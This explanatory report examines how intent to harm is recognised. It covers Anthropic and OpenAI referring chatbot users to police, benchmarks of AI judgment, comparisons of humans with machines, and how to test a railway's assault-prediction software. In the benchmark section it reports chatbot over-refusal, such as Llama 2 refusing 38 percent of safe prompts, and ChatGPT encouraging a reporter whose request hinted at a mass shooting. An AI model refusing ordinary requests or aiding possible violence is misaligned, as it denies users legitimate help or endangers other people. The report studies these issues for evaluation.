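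The police held the farmer for 54 days, and he left custody on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. Demirel (2026), in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi*, attributes the release to delays in the investigation, so the release does not clear him. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies matter because the same sentence means something different if the chatbot had just suggested a role-playing game. Brazilian experts consulted by Diniz (2026) in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* also stress that the whole conversation should be analyzed.

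The referral may have saved the boy's life, but the arrest alone can't show that. Police made the arrest because of the referral, so counting it as proof that the referral was correct would be circular. The man was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, so he must have been arrested around June 20, and his case probably isn't among the referrals OpenAI counted for July to September.

*‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an arrest in Lee County, Florida, that followed a report by Anthropic. According to the arrest report, a woman told Claude on September 26 that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and a human team reviewed them and contacted the police. Deputies arrested her at home. According to the sheriff, she later said she uses AI like a "diary."

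Prosecutors charged her under a Florida law against written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. A conviction would establish that she made a threat, but not that she meant to carry it out. Her explanation doesn't settle what she intended either, since someone who had planned an attack would have reason to give the same one. A test of intent recognition should therefore label her intent as unknown.

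### Anthropic's reports about threats to itself

Anthropic's privacy policy lets it share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. According to Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which draws on police records that the San Francisco Standard obtained, Anthropic filed at least nine reports with the San Francisco police in 2026 about threats to its staff. Five of these threats came from conversations with Claude or customer support, and in all five Anthropic gave the police identifying details such as names, email addresses and phone numbers.

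Anthropic's security staff doubted some of the threats made against the company. On July 29, a user told Claude that they would take 20 pounds of explosives to Anthropic's headquarters that afternoon. Anthropic reported this the next day, after the deadline had passed, and the analyst who spoke to the police did not find the threat credible because no attack had occurred. In August, a user wrote that he had bought a semiautomatic rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights." He later told a reporter that he had not been serious. The employee who reported him wasn't worried about his own safety but wanted the incident on record. A man in Oklahoma who was angry about a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. Staff did believe this threat, because a background check had turned up past violence.

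Anthropic filed some of these reports to have a record in case the person did something later, as any employer might after a threatening phone call, and not because its staff had judged that the person meant harm. Counting every report as an alarm would give Anthropic a lower precision than its staff's judgment deserves, but counting none would omit cases in which police received real people's names. Anthropic was also judging possible threats against itself, so it may have reported some that it would have let pass if they had concerned someone else.

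In at least one case, Anthropic gave the FBI the messages and data of a man who had threatened its headquarters, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026). South Korean police visited him and found no dangerous materials. That makes a false alarm more likely, but someone can mean a threat before owning a weapon.

### Can language models tell a planner from a novelist?

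Most tests of language models measure whether a chatbot answers a request, not whether its maker should report the user. Both decisions depend on recognizing the user's purpose, so the tests are still informative.

One method uses prompts that look alike but differ in purpose. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) contains 250 safe prompts, some of which sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process (a running program), and 200 contrasting prompts that are unsafe. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, fully refused 38 percent of the safe prompts, apparently because it reacted to words such as "kill." Models have improved a great deal since then, but over-refusal, the chatbot's version of a false alarm, persisted in 2025, when *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues) tested 29 models with harmless prompts that sounded toxic.

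A careful reader can usually sort the *XSTest* prompts because the wording reveals the purpose. Cases are harder when the same words can appear in different circumstances. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) placed requests in different contexts and asked more than 2,000 people whether a chatbot should answer. The context significantly changed people's judgments. The models, especially commercial ones, tended to disagree with people when the context made a request safe.

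A Mother Jones reporter tested ChatGPT in the spring of 2026. He first asked how to keep an AR-15 rifle from jamming and got seven tips. When he asked again and added that he wanted to train himself to hit many things very quickly, the chatbot offered further tips and some encouragement. The added detail could suggest a planned mass shooting, but someone training for a shooting competition could write the same thing. The test also doesn't show how well monitoring works, because users can't see whether the software flagged their conversation.

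Warning signs may also be spread over weeks. Before a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, the suspect had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, asked what happens to school shooters in court, and asked when the student union would be busiest. The last question could also have come from a student trying to avoid queues. Minutes before the shooting, he asked how to take the safety off a shotgun. OpenAI has since strengthened ChatGPT's ability to recognize such patterns across long conversations.

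Weak signs of hostile intent add up to much less evidence when they share a cause. Suppose a user sends 20 messages, each 1.5 times as common among people planning an attack as among everyone else. If the messages were independent, they would multiply the odds of hostile intent by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. But a student writing a crime novel might send all 20 for that one innocent reason, and then they provide little more evidence than one message would. A fair test of long conversations therefore needs many harmless users who talk about violence for weeks, such as novelists, historians and people with disturbing thoughts who would never act on them.

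OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91 percent of more than 1,000 long, difficult test conversations about suicide, up from 77 percent. The clinicians who rated the responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so the correct answers were uncertain. The test measured how the chatbot replied and did not cover plans to hurt other people.

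Test sets of this size are also far too small to evaluate a system that screens hundreds of millions of people. A model that made no mistakes on 250 safe prompts could still wrongly flag about 1.2 percent of safe prompts in wider use. If a monitoring system flagged harmless users at that rate, it would flag almost 10 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users.

### The counts a company would have to publish

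OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and to update it every six months. Rijo points out that the company hasn't listed the figures the report will contain. Outsiders would need at least the following to estimate hit rate and precision.

| Count | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Users whose conversations the software screened, and users it did not cover | Whom the other figures describe |
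| Accounts flagged, and how many flags reviewers dismissed, escalated or answered with a ban | How many cases each stage removes |
| Referrals by country and type of threat | How often the company calls the police |
| Referrals in which the police confirmed a plan, ruled one out or never found out | A range for precision |
| Attackers who turned out to have accounts, and how far each case got | An upper limit on the hit rate |
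| Results from a random check of dismissed flags | How many dangerous users the reviewers let go |

Suppose a company refers 200 people to the police in a quarter. The police confirm a plan in 60 cases, rule one out in 50 and never settle the other 90. Precision, the share of referred people who had a plan, is then between 30 percent (60 of 200) and 75 percent (150 of 200). If five people whom the company did not refer go on to attack someone, the hit rate, the share of people with plans whom the company referred, is at most 97 percent (150 of 155). The true hit rate could be far lower because this count leaves out people who had plans but were neither referred nor known to have attacked anyone (the selective labels problem).

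Known attackers would be fairly easy to count. OpenAI searched for the Florida State suspect's account after the attack and found Van Rootselaar's second account once her name was public. It could run the same search whenever the police charge someone with a serious attack.

The first row matters because companies see little of what some users write. Mother Jones reports that more than 9 million people use ChatGPT through business plans, whose content AI companies generally don't examine. A person with knowledge of OpenAI's safety operations called this "a total blind spot." Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will soon be able to end conversations in which someone fixates on violence. This will complicate comparisons over time, because reviewers will have less to read when a conversation ends early. If referrals then fell, outsiders would not know whether fewer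 people were planning attacks or reviewers had less evidence.

### Should companies report more users?

One argument for wider reporting is that usually only the company can see a conversation with a chatbot, whereas classmates and relatives can see a threatening post on social media and call someone. Threat assessment professionals told Mother Jones that many mass shootings followed a failure to share information, in which a teacher, a relative and a coworker each knew something but nobody combined what they knew. Banning a user doesn't pass on what the company knows. A source in Canadian law enforcement thought OpenAI had been trying to limit its own risk by banning the user and letting them move to another chatbot.

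Part of the privacy objection is that planned attacks are so rare that a looser reporting threshold mostly adds harmless people. Michael German, a former FBI agent who investigated violent extremists, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms," and that the police have often responded badly to accurate reports. OpenAI has also cited the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. Wider reporting may also reduce the evidence available, because if people with violent thoughts learn that a chatbot reports them, some will stop typing them, including those who might otherwise have taken the chatbot's advice to call a helpline.

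In August 2025, OpenAI stated that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. But many mass shooters are suicidal, as Van Rootselaar was, so a conversation can involve both self-harm and planned violence, which makes the two hard to separate.

As with the rail network's alarm, the right threshold depends on what happens next. A report that can lead to 54 days in jail needs strong evidence. A much lower threshold is defensible if the report goes to a threat assessment team that can quietly check what schools, doctors and the police already know. The team may find out that the user is a novelist before anyone visits them. Such teams would have to exist in each user's country and have the legal power to check those records. Without them, lowering the threshold mainly sends more names to the police.

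## Can a machine's performance be compared with a human's?

Before a company or police force hands more of this work to software, it needs to know whether the software judges better than the people who do the job now. That requires a human baseline, the measured performance of specified people on the same task. Comparing a single accuracy figure for each is not enough and can make the worse judge look better.

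Suppose people and a machine judge the same 200 recordings, 100 of hostile people and 100 of harmless people, and that missing a hostile person does as much harm as 20 false alarms.

| | Hits | False alarms | Correct answers | Cost, counted in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84 | 50 | 67% | 16 × 20 + 50 = 370 |
| Machine | 70 | 20 | 75% | 30 × 20 + 20 = 620 |
| Same machine, lower threshold | about 91 | 50 | 71% | about 222 |

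The machine gives more correct answers than the people, but its errors do more harm because it misses nearly twice as many attackers. The last row shows that the extra harm comes from where the machine's threshold is set. In the bell-curve model, the machine has a sensitivity (d′) of z(0.70) − z(0.20), or about 1.37, compared with about 1 for the people. If its owner lowers the threshold until it raises as many false alarms as the people do, it catches about 91 attackers, compared with their 84. If the people instead raised only 20 false alarms, as the machine did at first, they would catch about 56 attackers, compared with its 70.

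A fair comparison needs the whole ROC curve for each side, which shows the hit rate at every false-alarm rate. The curves can cross. For example, software might recognize the 40 percent of attackers who let a weapon show, never mistake anything else for a weapon, and guess about everyone else. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it catches 41 percent of attackers, while people with a d′ of 1 catch about 9 percent. At a false-alarm rate of 50 percent, it catches 70 percent and the people catch 84 percent. Neither is better in general, so the buyer has to know which false-alarm rate is acceptable.

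Software produces a score, so drawing its curve is easy. People who answer only yes or no provide one point each, and averaging those points makes them look worse than they are. Guards A and B from the start of this report both had a d′ of 1, but averaging their results gives 67 percent hits and 33 percent false alarms, a d′ of 0.88. A machine with 69 percent hits and 33 percent false alarms would beat that average despite being slightly worse than either guard. Testers can avoid this by asking people how sure they are. The camera operators who rated clips from 1 to 6 each gave testers five possible thresholds.

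### Conditions for a fair comparison

Each side must also get a fair chance to show what it can do.

| What should match | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Information | The software receives sound, while the guards watch silent video |
| Time | Guards see each clip once, while the software can process every frame repeatedly |
| Base rate | Half the test clips show attackers, but guards at work almost never meet one |
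| Costs | The guards' employer tells them to avoid misses, while the company tunes its software for the most correct answers |
| Cases | The software trained on some of the test clips |
| Permitted answers | Guards may say "unsure", but the software must choose |

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone explains why such details matter by separating competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They know something about gravity, but their poor hand control hides it.

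Firestone proposes three ways to keep such limits from deciding a comparison between people and machines. First, testers can give the machine human limits. Some altered pictures fool image-recognition software but look unchanged to people. When researchers filtered the pictures through a model of the human retina, the alterations that still fooled the software also misled people who saw the pictures briefly. Second, testers can give people the machine's limits. Software that labeled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle" seemed absurd, but people who had to choose from the same short list of labels often chose as it did. Third, testers can adapt the task to each side. Software recognized small fragments of pictures in a more human way when researchers used fragments chosen for the software rather than for people.

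Firestone wants to know whether minds and machines work alike, while a buyer wants to know whether software can do a guard's job. Giving the guard and the software the same 16 seconds of silent video shows which reads that video better. But a guard can also question people, so a buyer who wants to replace the guard has to compare the software with everything the guard does under working conditions. The guard can do better on one test and the software on the other, so a seller who has run only the video test has not answered the buyer's question.

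Developers seldom report enough detail to judge whether a comparison was fair. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests for models that answer questions about images and video. Only 49 had a human baseline, and of those, one stated a time limit and one stated the screen resolution. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the resources they had, and any difference between their test and the machine's. It also asks developers without a human baseline to explain why and offer another point of reference. These requirements would suit tests of intent equally well.

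Whether a system matches human performance can depend on which people it is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. That sample suits a claim about people in general, but a transit authority considering replacing its guards needs a sample of its guards, since criminal investigators did better than students on the same footage in the airport theft study. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that baselines can suggest a standard human ability that does not exist. For instance, including babies and people with age-related cognitive decline would make "human level" easier to reach.

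An unrepresentative setting can also make the human benchmark too low. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, cites a study in which raters called 78 percent of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions good or very good, compared with 22 percent of doctors' answers. The doctors had been replying to strangers on Reddit, and may take more care with their own patients. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes the opposite mistake, "anthropofabulation", in which critics score machines against an inflated idea of human ability. For example, a critic who faults software for misjudging a man with his hand in his coat should first check how often guards misjudge the same behavior.

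### Two tests on violent video

Direct comparisons on threatening behavior are scarce, but researchers published two on violent video in November 2026, and they seem to contradict each other.

*A3Bench* (Baker, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 configurations of AI models on short clips, most of which showed aggression such as fights. Multiple-choice questions asked what was happening, who was the aggressor and who was the victim. The best model answered 47 percent correctly, while 34 people, who answered five questions each, got 83.5 percent. With only 170 answers, the human figure could be off by about six points either way, but that is small compared with the 36-point gap. The people also did not get an easier mix of questions, since weighting the best model's results by their mix of question types leaves its score at about 46 percent.

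The models often confused people's roles, labeling an average of 37 percent of victims and 32 percent of bystanders as aggressors. In a separate test of four models, most recognized inappropriate behavior in 78 to 90 percent of the aggressive clips but were right on at most about 60 percent of the harmless ones. That is a hit rate of roughly 80 to 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of about 40 percent or more, which reflects a low threshold like guard A's.

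Some of the gap may come from how the researchers posed the questions. When Baker and colleagues told models to work out the participants' roles before answering, five of six improved, one from 43 to 50 percent. In Firestone's terms, the original format had hidden some of that model's competence. The 17 configurations also did not include the strongest models of late 2026, so the current gap may be smaller.

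By contrast, *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke, 2026) describes a single model that was almost always right. It used both picture and sound to decide whether a security operator needed to look at each of 799 clips, mostly from films and online videos. Its F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.968.

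The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. An explosion or a gunfight in a film is easy to recognize as violence, while working out who started a scuffle requires following each person. Neither test required predicting violence from behavior that was still harmless, so neither shows how people and machines compare at judging intent.

Mokhtari and colleagues also report that their two annotators relied on sound or speech for 86 and 94 percent of the clips they thought an operator should see. Most of the street-camera experiments with guards and police officers used silent clips, so it would be unfair to compare their results with those of software that has a microphone.

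### When the correct answers come from people

Both video tests used human judgments as the correct answers, so they can't show that a machine is better than the people who supplied the labels. Suppose raters agree on a label for each of 100 clips, and 80 of the labels are right. A machine that always identified intent correctly would score 80 percent, while one that copied all the raters' labels, including the 20 mistakes, would score 100 percent.

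A test of agreement with human raters can show that a machine could stand in for one of them. If two raters agree with each other on 90 percent of clips and the machine agrees with each of them just as often, replacing one of them with the machine would change little.

Mokhtari and colleagues checked the existing labels by asking their annotators to judge a sample of clips afresh. One annotator agreed with the labels on 98 percent of the clips they could decide, and the other agreed on all of theirs. But most of the clips were clear-cut, as the paper acknowledges, so the agreement is weak evidence that the labels are reliable in borderline cases. Those cases matter most for stopping violence before it starts. One clip labeled "normal" shows men trying to pull a girl out of a tree, and another shows people on motorcycles closing in on a car to attack those inside. One annotator wanted an operator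 to look at both, but a system that flagged them would have lost points. Both annotators were unsure about a clip of threatening stares.

Testers need evidence that does not come from the raters, such as what happened later, to find out whether the machine or the raters judge better. They need it mainly for clips on which the two disagree, because clips that both judge alike don't affect the comparison.

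### Professional judgment against formulas

Studies of reoffending can score predictions against records of whether people were later arrested again. An arrest is a proxy label with all the faults described earlier, but at least it does not come from the people making the predictions.

Psychologists have long compared clinical prediction, in which a professional weighs the facts by judgment, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula combines them. The formulas are usually more accurate. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2006 meta-analysis of 41 studies that found statistical methods "clearly superior" for predicting violence and other crime. But the older evidence is weak. According to *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, two-thirds of the studies behind such reviews date from the 1980s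 or earlier, and 89 percent had serious flaws. Many used a legal decision in place of a professional's prediction, although a judge may release someone for reasons other than low risk.

*Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* avoids much of this problem by including only studies that compared the two directly. Across 31 studies and 45,673 judgments, the tools still predicted violent offending better than professionals using unstructured judgment.

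One well-known experiment seemed to show the opposite. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) asked 400 people online to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. Each person judged 50 defendants from short descriptions of their age, sex, charge and criminal record, and 20 people judged each of the 1,000 defendants. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the majority vote was right for 67 percent of defendants. The court program COMPAS was right for 65.2 percent, although it uses 137 pieces of information and the participants had seven. The difference was not statistically significant. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* reports that several commentators use this result to argue that such tools are no more accurate than lay people, which would make expert testimony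 based on them superfluous.

The human score depends on whether one measures individuals or a crowd. *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2018) shows that individuals averaged 62 percent accuracy and ranged from 38 to 80, so the crowd did better than its typical member. A court would normally use a machine to replace or assist one judge, not a committee of 20, so the individual figure is the more relevant baseline. The wide range does not prove that some people were much better than others. If all 400 had a true accuracy of 62 percent, luck alone would spread their scores on 50 cases from roughly 40 to 80 percent. Measuring differences in skill would require each person to judge many more cases.

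Bansak also objects that counting right and wrong answers at one threshold ignores the probabilities that courts use. The crowd was often overconfident when most of its members predicted that a defendant would reoffend. Simple statistical models trained on the same facts gave more accurate probabilities.

Lin and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 645 participants. In the original, participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Lin and colleagues gave this feedback to only some participants and added a rarer outcome, rearrest for a violent crime.

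| Outcome to predict | Base rate | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest | 48% | 64% correct | 62% correct | 65% correct |
| Rearrest for a violent crime | 11% | 83% correct | 60% correct | 89% correct |

For the common outcome, the researchers got nearly the same result as Dressel and Farid. For the rare one, rearrest for violence, people without feedback did much worse than COMPAS, although the researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate. These people were wrong about 40 percent of defendants. Only 11 percent of defendants were rearrested for violence, so even if people missed all of those cases, they also wrongly predicted violence for at least about a third of the other defendants.

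COMPAS's 89 percent accuracy is the same as you would get by predicting that nobody would be rearrested for violence. Ranking people by risk gives a more useful comparison. In one group of people on probation, 9 percent returned to prison. The half that participants rated riskiest contained 58 percent of those who returned, compared with the 50 percent expected in a random half. An existing risk tool put 74 percent of them in its riskiest half, and the researchers' own model put 80 percent. The participants and the models all had detailed information about each person, such as their work and drug use, which improved the models' rankings but hardly helped the participants.

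Guards work under the conditions in which Lin and colleagues found people weakest: attacks are rare, there are many details to weigh, and guards almost never learn whether they judged correctly. This is a reason to expect a formula to beat guards, but only if someone can build a good one. Lin and colleagues trained their COMPAS model on 6,214 defendants whose later arrests they knew. No station has records of thousands of passengers whose intentions are known, so success at predicting rearrest does not carry over to judging intent from camera footage.

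### Equal scores can hide different errors

The people and COMPAS were about equally accurate but agreed on only 69.2 percent of the defendants. The agreement rate and the two accuracy figures are enough to work out how the two sets of errors overlapped.

| | COMPAS right | COMPAS wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 507 | 163 |
| People wrong | 145 | 185 |

If a court switched from the crowd's predictions to COMPAS, accuracy would fall by less than two percentage points, but 308 of the 1,000 defendants would get a different prediction. A person who could always tell which of the two to believe would be right about 815 defendants. Nobody can do that, but the figure shows how much room there is for improvement. The table also shows that the crowd and COMPAS tend to be wrong about the same defendants, because some people are hard to predict. Both were wrong about 185 defendants, whereas two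 judges with the same accuracies and unrelated errors would both be wrong about 115.

Repeated errors matter more when one program replaces many people. Suppose an attacker passes three guards on the way to a target, each with the example machine's original hit rate of 70 percent. If the guards' errors are independent, all three miss him 2.7 percent of the time (0.3³). If the same software replaces all three guards and misses him the first time because of how he moves, it will probably miss him the other two times as well, so the chance of missing him all three times could be close to 30 percent.

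Identical software could also stop the same harmless travelers at all three stations, every day. Human guards share habits and prejudices, so their judgments are neither fully independent nor identical. Buying a second program may not help much, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared models with committees of three people on 3,957 questions, many of which asked whether an AI system was deceiving someone or planning something unsafe. The errors of two models, Sonnet and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model and a committee, so people gave a model a more useful second opinion than another model did. The committees got 62.5 percent right and Sonnet 65.3 percent, but the scores were close partly because the researchers had left out sets of questions on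 which a model did too well.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and language models tend to err in the same direction when they forecast real events. Instructing the models to reason differently from people did not reliably change this.

### People who work with machine advice

Many systems leave the final decision to a person, but the two together may do worse than one of them would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23.

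People and AI working together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One team ran the same experiment on different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. On photographs of birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 with the AI's help. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 with the AI's help, less than the AI's 73. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are bad at a task are also bad at knowing when to trust the machine. If that holds for judging hostile intent, where Adiarte and colleagues found most participants near chance, a guard who can overrule good software may often make its decisions less accurate.

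Two common remedies, displaying the AI's confidence and explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and models have improved greatly since, so the AI is now the stronger partner more often.

People can also defer too much, which researchers call overreliance. In the study by Shi and colleagues, some raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, with a short reason for each. Their overall accuracy was 61.7 percent, compared with 62.5 percent for raters without this help. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, their accuracy was only 20.6 percent, compared with 36.7 percent. They gave about 220 fewer correct answers on those questions, nearly balanced by about 190 more on the questions Sonnet got right. A tester who compared only overall accuracy would have thought the advice harmless. The raters were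 not randomly assigned to get help, so part of the difference may have another cause.

Raters were also worse at recognizing danger when they had AI help. Alone, they recognized 89.7 percent of the detailed plans that were unsafe for an AI agent to carry out, compared with 81.2 and 84.9 percent with two kinds of AI help. Choosing automatically between the person's answer and the machine's did not fully close the gap. Across 260 combinations of tasks and methods, the best selection rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

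*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing a judgment of hostile intent. Participants in a simulation identified people as enemy fighters or civilians, then received a robot's opinion. When the robot disagreed, which it did at random, participants reversed their identifications. Nobody's life was at stake, which may have made changing an answer easier than it would be for a soldier. The task was also deliberately uncertain, and people may give a robot's opinion more weight when they are unsure of what they saw.

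A buyer who plans to keep a person in charge needs to measure the performance of the person alone, the software alone, and the two together. The cases where the software is wrong are the most informative, because having a person in charge can prevent harm only in those cases.

### Is human performance the right bar?

One view is that software should only have to outperform the people it replaces. Guards already judge passengers badly and with racial bias. If software with a d′ of 1.4 replaces guards with a d′ of 1, it can stop more attackers while bothering fewer innocent people. Rejecting the software because it makes mistakes would mean keeping guards who make more. This argument is strongest where someone has to decide anyway, as when a court must release or detain a defendant, or a ship's captain must respond to an approaching boat.

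Others object that a weak human baseline would justify using a weak system. Being better than a coin toss is not reason enough to buy an alarm, and people who try to recognize hidden weapons do little better than that. Unlike a court, a station can also choose not to judge anyone. The example from the start of this section shows how much this option matters. Suppose the same people and machine now judge 10,000 passengers, of whom 100 are hostile, and a miss still counts as much as 20 false alarms.

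| | Missed attackers | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16 | 4,950 | 5,270 |
| Machine, original threshold | 30 | 1,980 | 2,580 |
| No alarms at all | 100 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Machine, best threshold | about 69 | about 315 | about 1,690 |

A seller could truthfully advertise that the machine halves the cost of human error, yet at its original threshold it does more harm than having no alarms. At its best threshold, it is about 15 percent better than having no alarms. The people could also improve by becoming much more cautious, but at best they would reach a cost of about 1,900. Here the human baseline helps the station choose between the two judges, and the third row shows whether it should use either.

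Software also judges far more people than guards can. If guards study 10,000 passengers a day and wrongly stop 10 percent of the harmless ones, they stop about 1,000 innocent people. Software with half their false-alarm rate that screens a million passengers a day wrongly stops about 50,000, so comparing false-alarm rates alone would miss the increase in wrongful stops. The software would also find attackers whom no guard looked at, which may justify the extra stops if they are brief and polite.

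## How should an intent-recognition system be tested?

Suppose a city railway is considering software that monitors its camera feeds and alerts staff when it predicts an assault. Passengers walk between the street and a train 2 million times a day, and ten of those walks end in the passenger assaulting someone. Staff can check 200 alarms a day.

If the system catches 8 of the 10 assaults, the other 192 of its 200 daily alarms are false and its precision is 4 percent. Those false alarms come from almost 2 million harmless passages, a rate of about 1 in 10,400. Achieving that rate while catching 80 percent of assaults requires a sensitivity (d′) of about 4.6. The people who watched the Nottingham crime clips had a d′ of about 1, and a judge with that sensitivity who raised 200 alarms a day would catch about one assault a month. The system may well fail, so the railway should run the cheapest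 tests first.

### Step 1: Write down the decision

The railway first has to state what staff will do when an alarm goes off. In this plan, a staff member walks over and asks the person whether they need help. Searching the person or calling the police would each need a separate test, with a stricter limit on false alarms.

The railway also has to define a hit. In this test, an alarm counts only if it comes at least 30 seconds before the first blow, because otherwise software that only recognizes fights in progress would score well. This definition measures how well the system predicts assaults, rather than intent. Someone who loses his temper and hits a person without planning to counts as hostile, and someone who gives up a planned attack counts as harmless, so the railway should not advertise a system tested this way as a detector of hostile intent.

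Misses harm assault victims, and false alarms harm passengers whom staff approach for no reason. If a check takes five minutes, 200 checks a day take about 17 hours of staff time. If staff prevent half of the assaults they hear about, they would make 50 checks for each assault prevented. A commuter who makes 500 passages a year would have about a 5 percent annual chance of an unnecessary approach if the errors fell at random. The railway has to decide whether this trade-off is acceptable before it sees any results, since afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever rates the system achieved.

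The limit on false alarms also protects the hit rate. If the false-alarm rate doubled, the system would raise 392 alarms a day, and staff could check about half of them. Unless they knew which to check first, they would reach only about four of the eight assaults the system had flagged.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that developers often train a model toward a goal that doesn't match its use. For example, if the contract for a chemical weapons alarm rewards only detection, training penalizes missed attacks so heavily that the device may raise too many false alarms to be usable. The guidebook also cautions against general-purpose scores such as F1, which weights precision and hit rate equally. The railway's system would have an F1 of 0.08, while a rival that raised 20 alarms a day and caught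 two assaults would score 0.13, despite missing six more assaults every day.

### Step 2: Collect the cases

At ten assaults a day, this railway has about 3,650 a year, enough to test the system on real cases. Terrorist attacks are too rare to test a system this way. Testers can identify assaults from police reports, staff injury logs and ambulance calls, find the footage, and end each clip 30 seconds before the first blow. Many victims never report an assault, so testers could also run ordinary fight-detection software over old recordings to find unreported ones. That software only has to recognize violence that has already started, which is easier than predicting it.

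Testers should keep two separate sets of harmless cases. They can measure the false-alarm rate on the first, which contains uncut recordings of whole days. They can find out what causes false alarms with the second, which contains harmless people who resemble attackers, such as friends play-fighting, couples arguing, passengers sprinting for a train, and someone pacing with a hand inside his coat.

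Suppose one passage in 1,000 involves such a lookalike, and the system flags 5 percent of lookalikes and 1 in 20,000 other passages. On an ordinary day with 2 million passages, it raises about 100 false alarms on the 2,000 lookalikes and another 100 on everyone else. On the day of a football match, when there might be 6,000 lookalikes, it raises about 400 in total. Because lookalikes cause half of the false alarms on an ordinary day, a test with almost no lookalikes would make the false alarm rate seem about half what it really is.

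Developers should not see the final test cases. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets binding procedures for operational tests of the department's AI systems, requires an independent test set that shares no cases with the development data. Testers keep this set from the developers, and it includes unfamiliar examples as well as ones that resemble the training data. For the railway, that means footage from stations and months that the developers never had. The manual also calls for the set to grow over time, so the railway would keep adding footage of new assaults and new causes of false alarms.

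The guidebook recommends a "data card" for each data set, which records where the data came from, when and why it was collected, what the labels mean, how developers altered it, and any known limitations. A buyer who reads that a vendor's assault clips came from actors, or from one nightclub district, can then test the system on footage of real assaults or footage from other places.

### Step 3: Calculate how many cases the test needs

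If the true false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent harmless cases is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*nf*)

If a system's false-alarm rate is a small number *f*, the chance that it raises no false alarms in *n* independent harmless cases is about e^(−*nf*), which falls to 5 percent when *nf* is about 3. A test with no false alarms in *n* such cases shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 harmless cases without a false alarm.

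That is the smallest possible test, and it would reject many good systems. Even a system with half the permitted false-alarm rate would usually raise at least one false alarm in 30,000 cases. Testers can allow for a few false alarms if they use more cases. The table shows how many cases they need to establish a rate below 1 in 10,400.

| False alarms the test allows | Harmless cases needed | Chance that a system with half the permitted rate passes |
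|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31,200 | 22% |
| 1 | 49,300 | 31% |
| 5 | 109,300 | 57% |
| 10 | 176,400 | 77% |

The railway can run the largest of these tests because it records 2 million passages every day. Testers don't need to label every passage, only check what happened after each alarm. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent, and 12 alarms set off at once by a stag party are not. They count as roughly one piece of evidence. The cases should also come from many stations and dates.

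The hit rate is harder to measure because assaults are rare. To estimate a rate *h* to within a margin *e* with 95 percent confidence, testers need about

*n* = 1.96² × *h* × (1 − *h*) / *e*²

Measuring a hit rate of 80 percent with a margin of 10 percentage points takes 62 assaults, and a margin of 5 points takes 246. With only 30 assaults, a system that catches 27 has a measured hit rate of 90 percent, but its true rate could be anywhere from roughly 73 to 98 percent. It would have to catch 29 to show that its true rate is above 80 percent.

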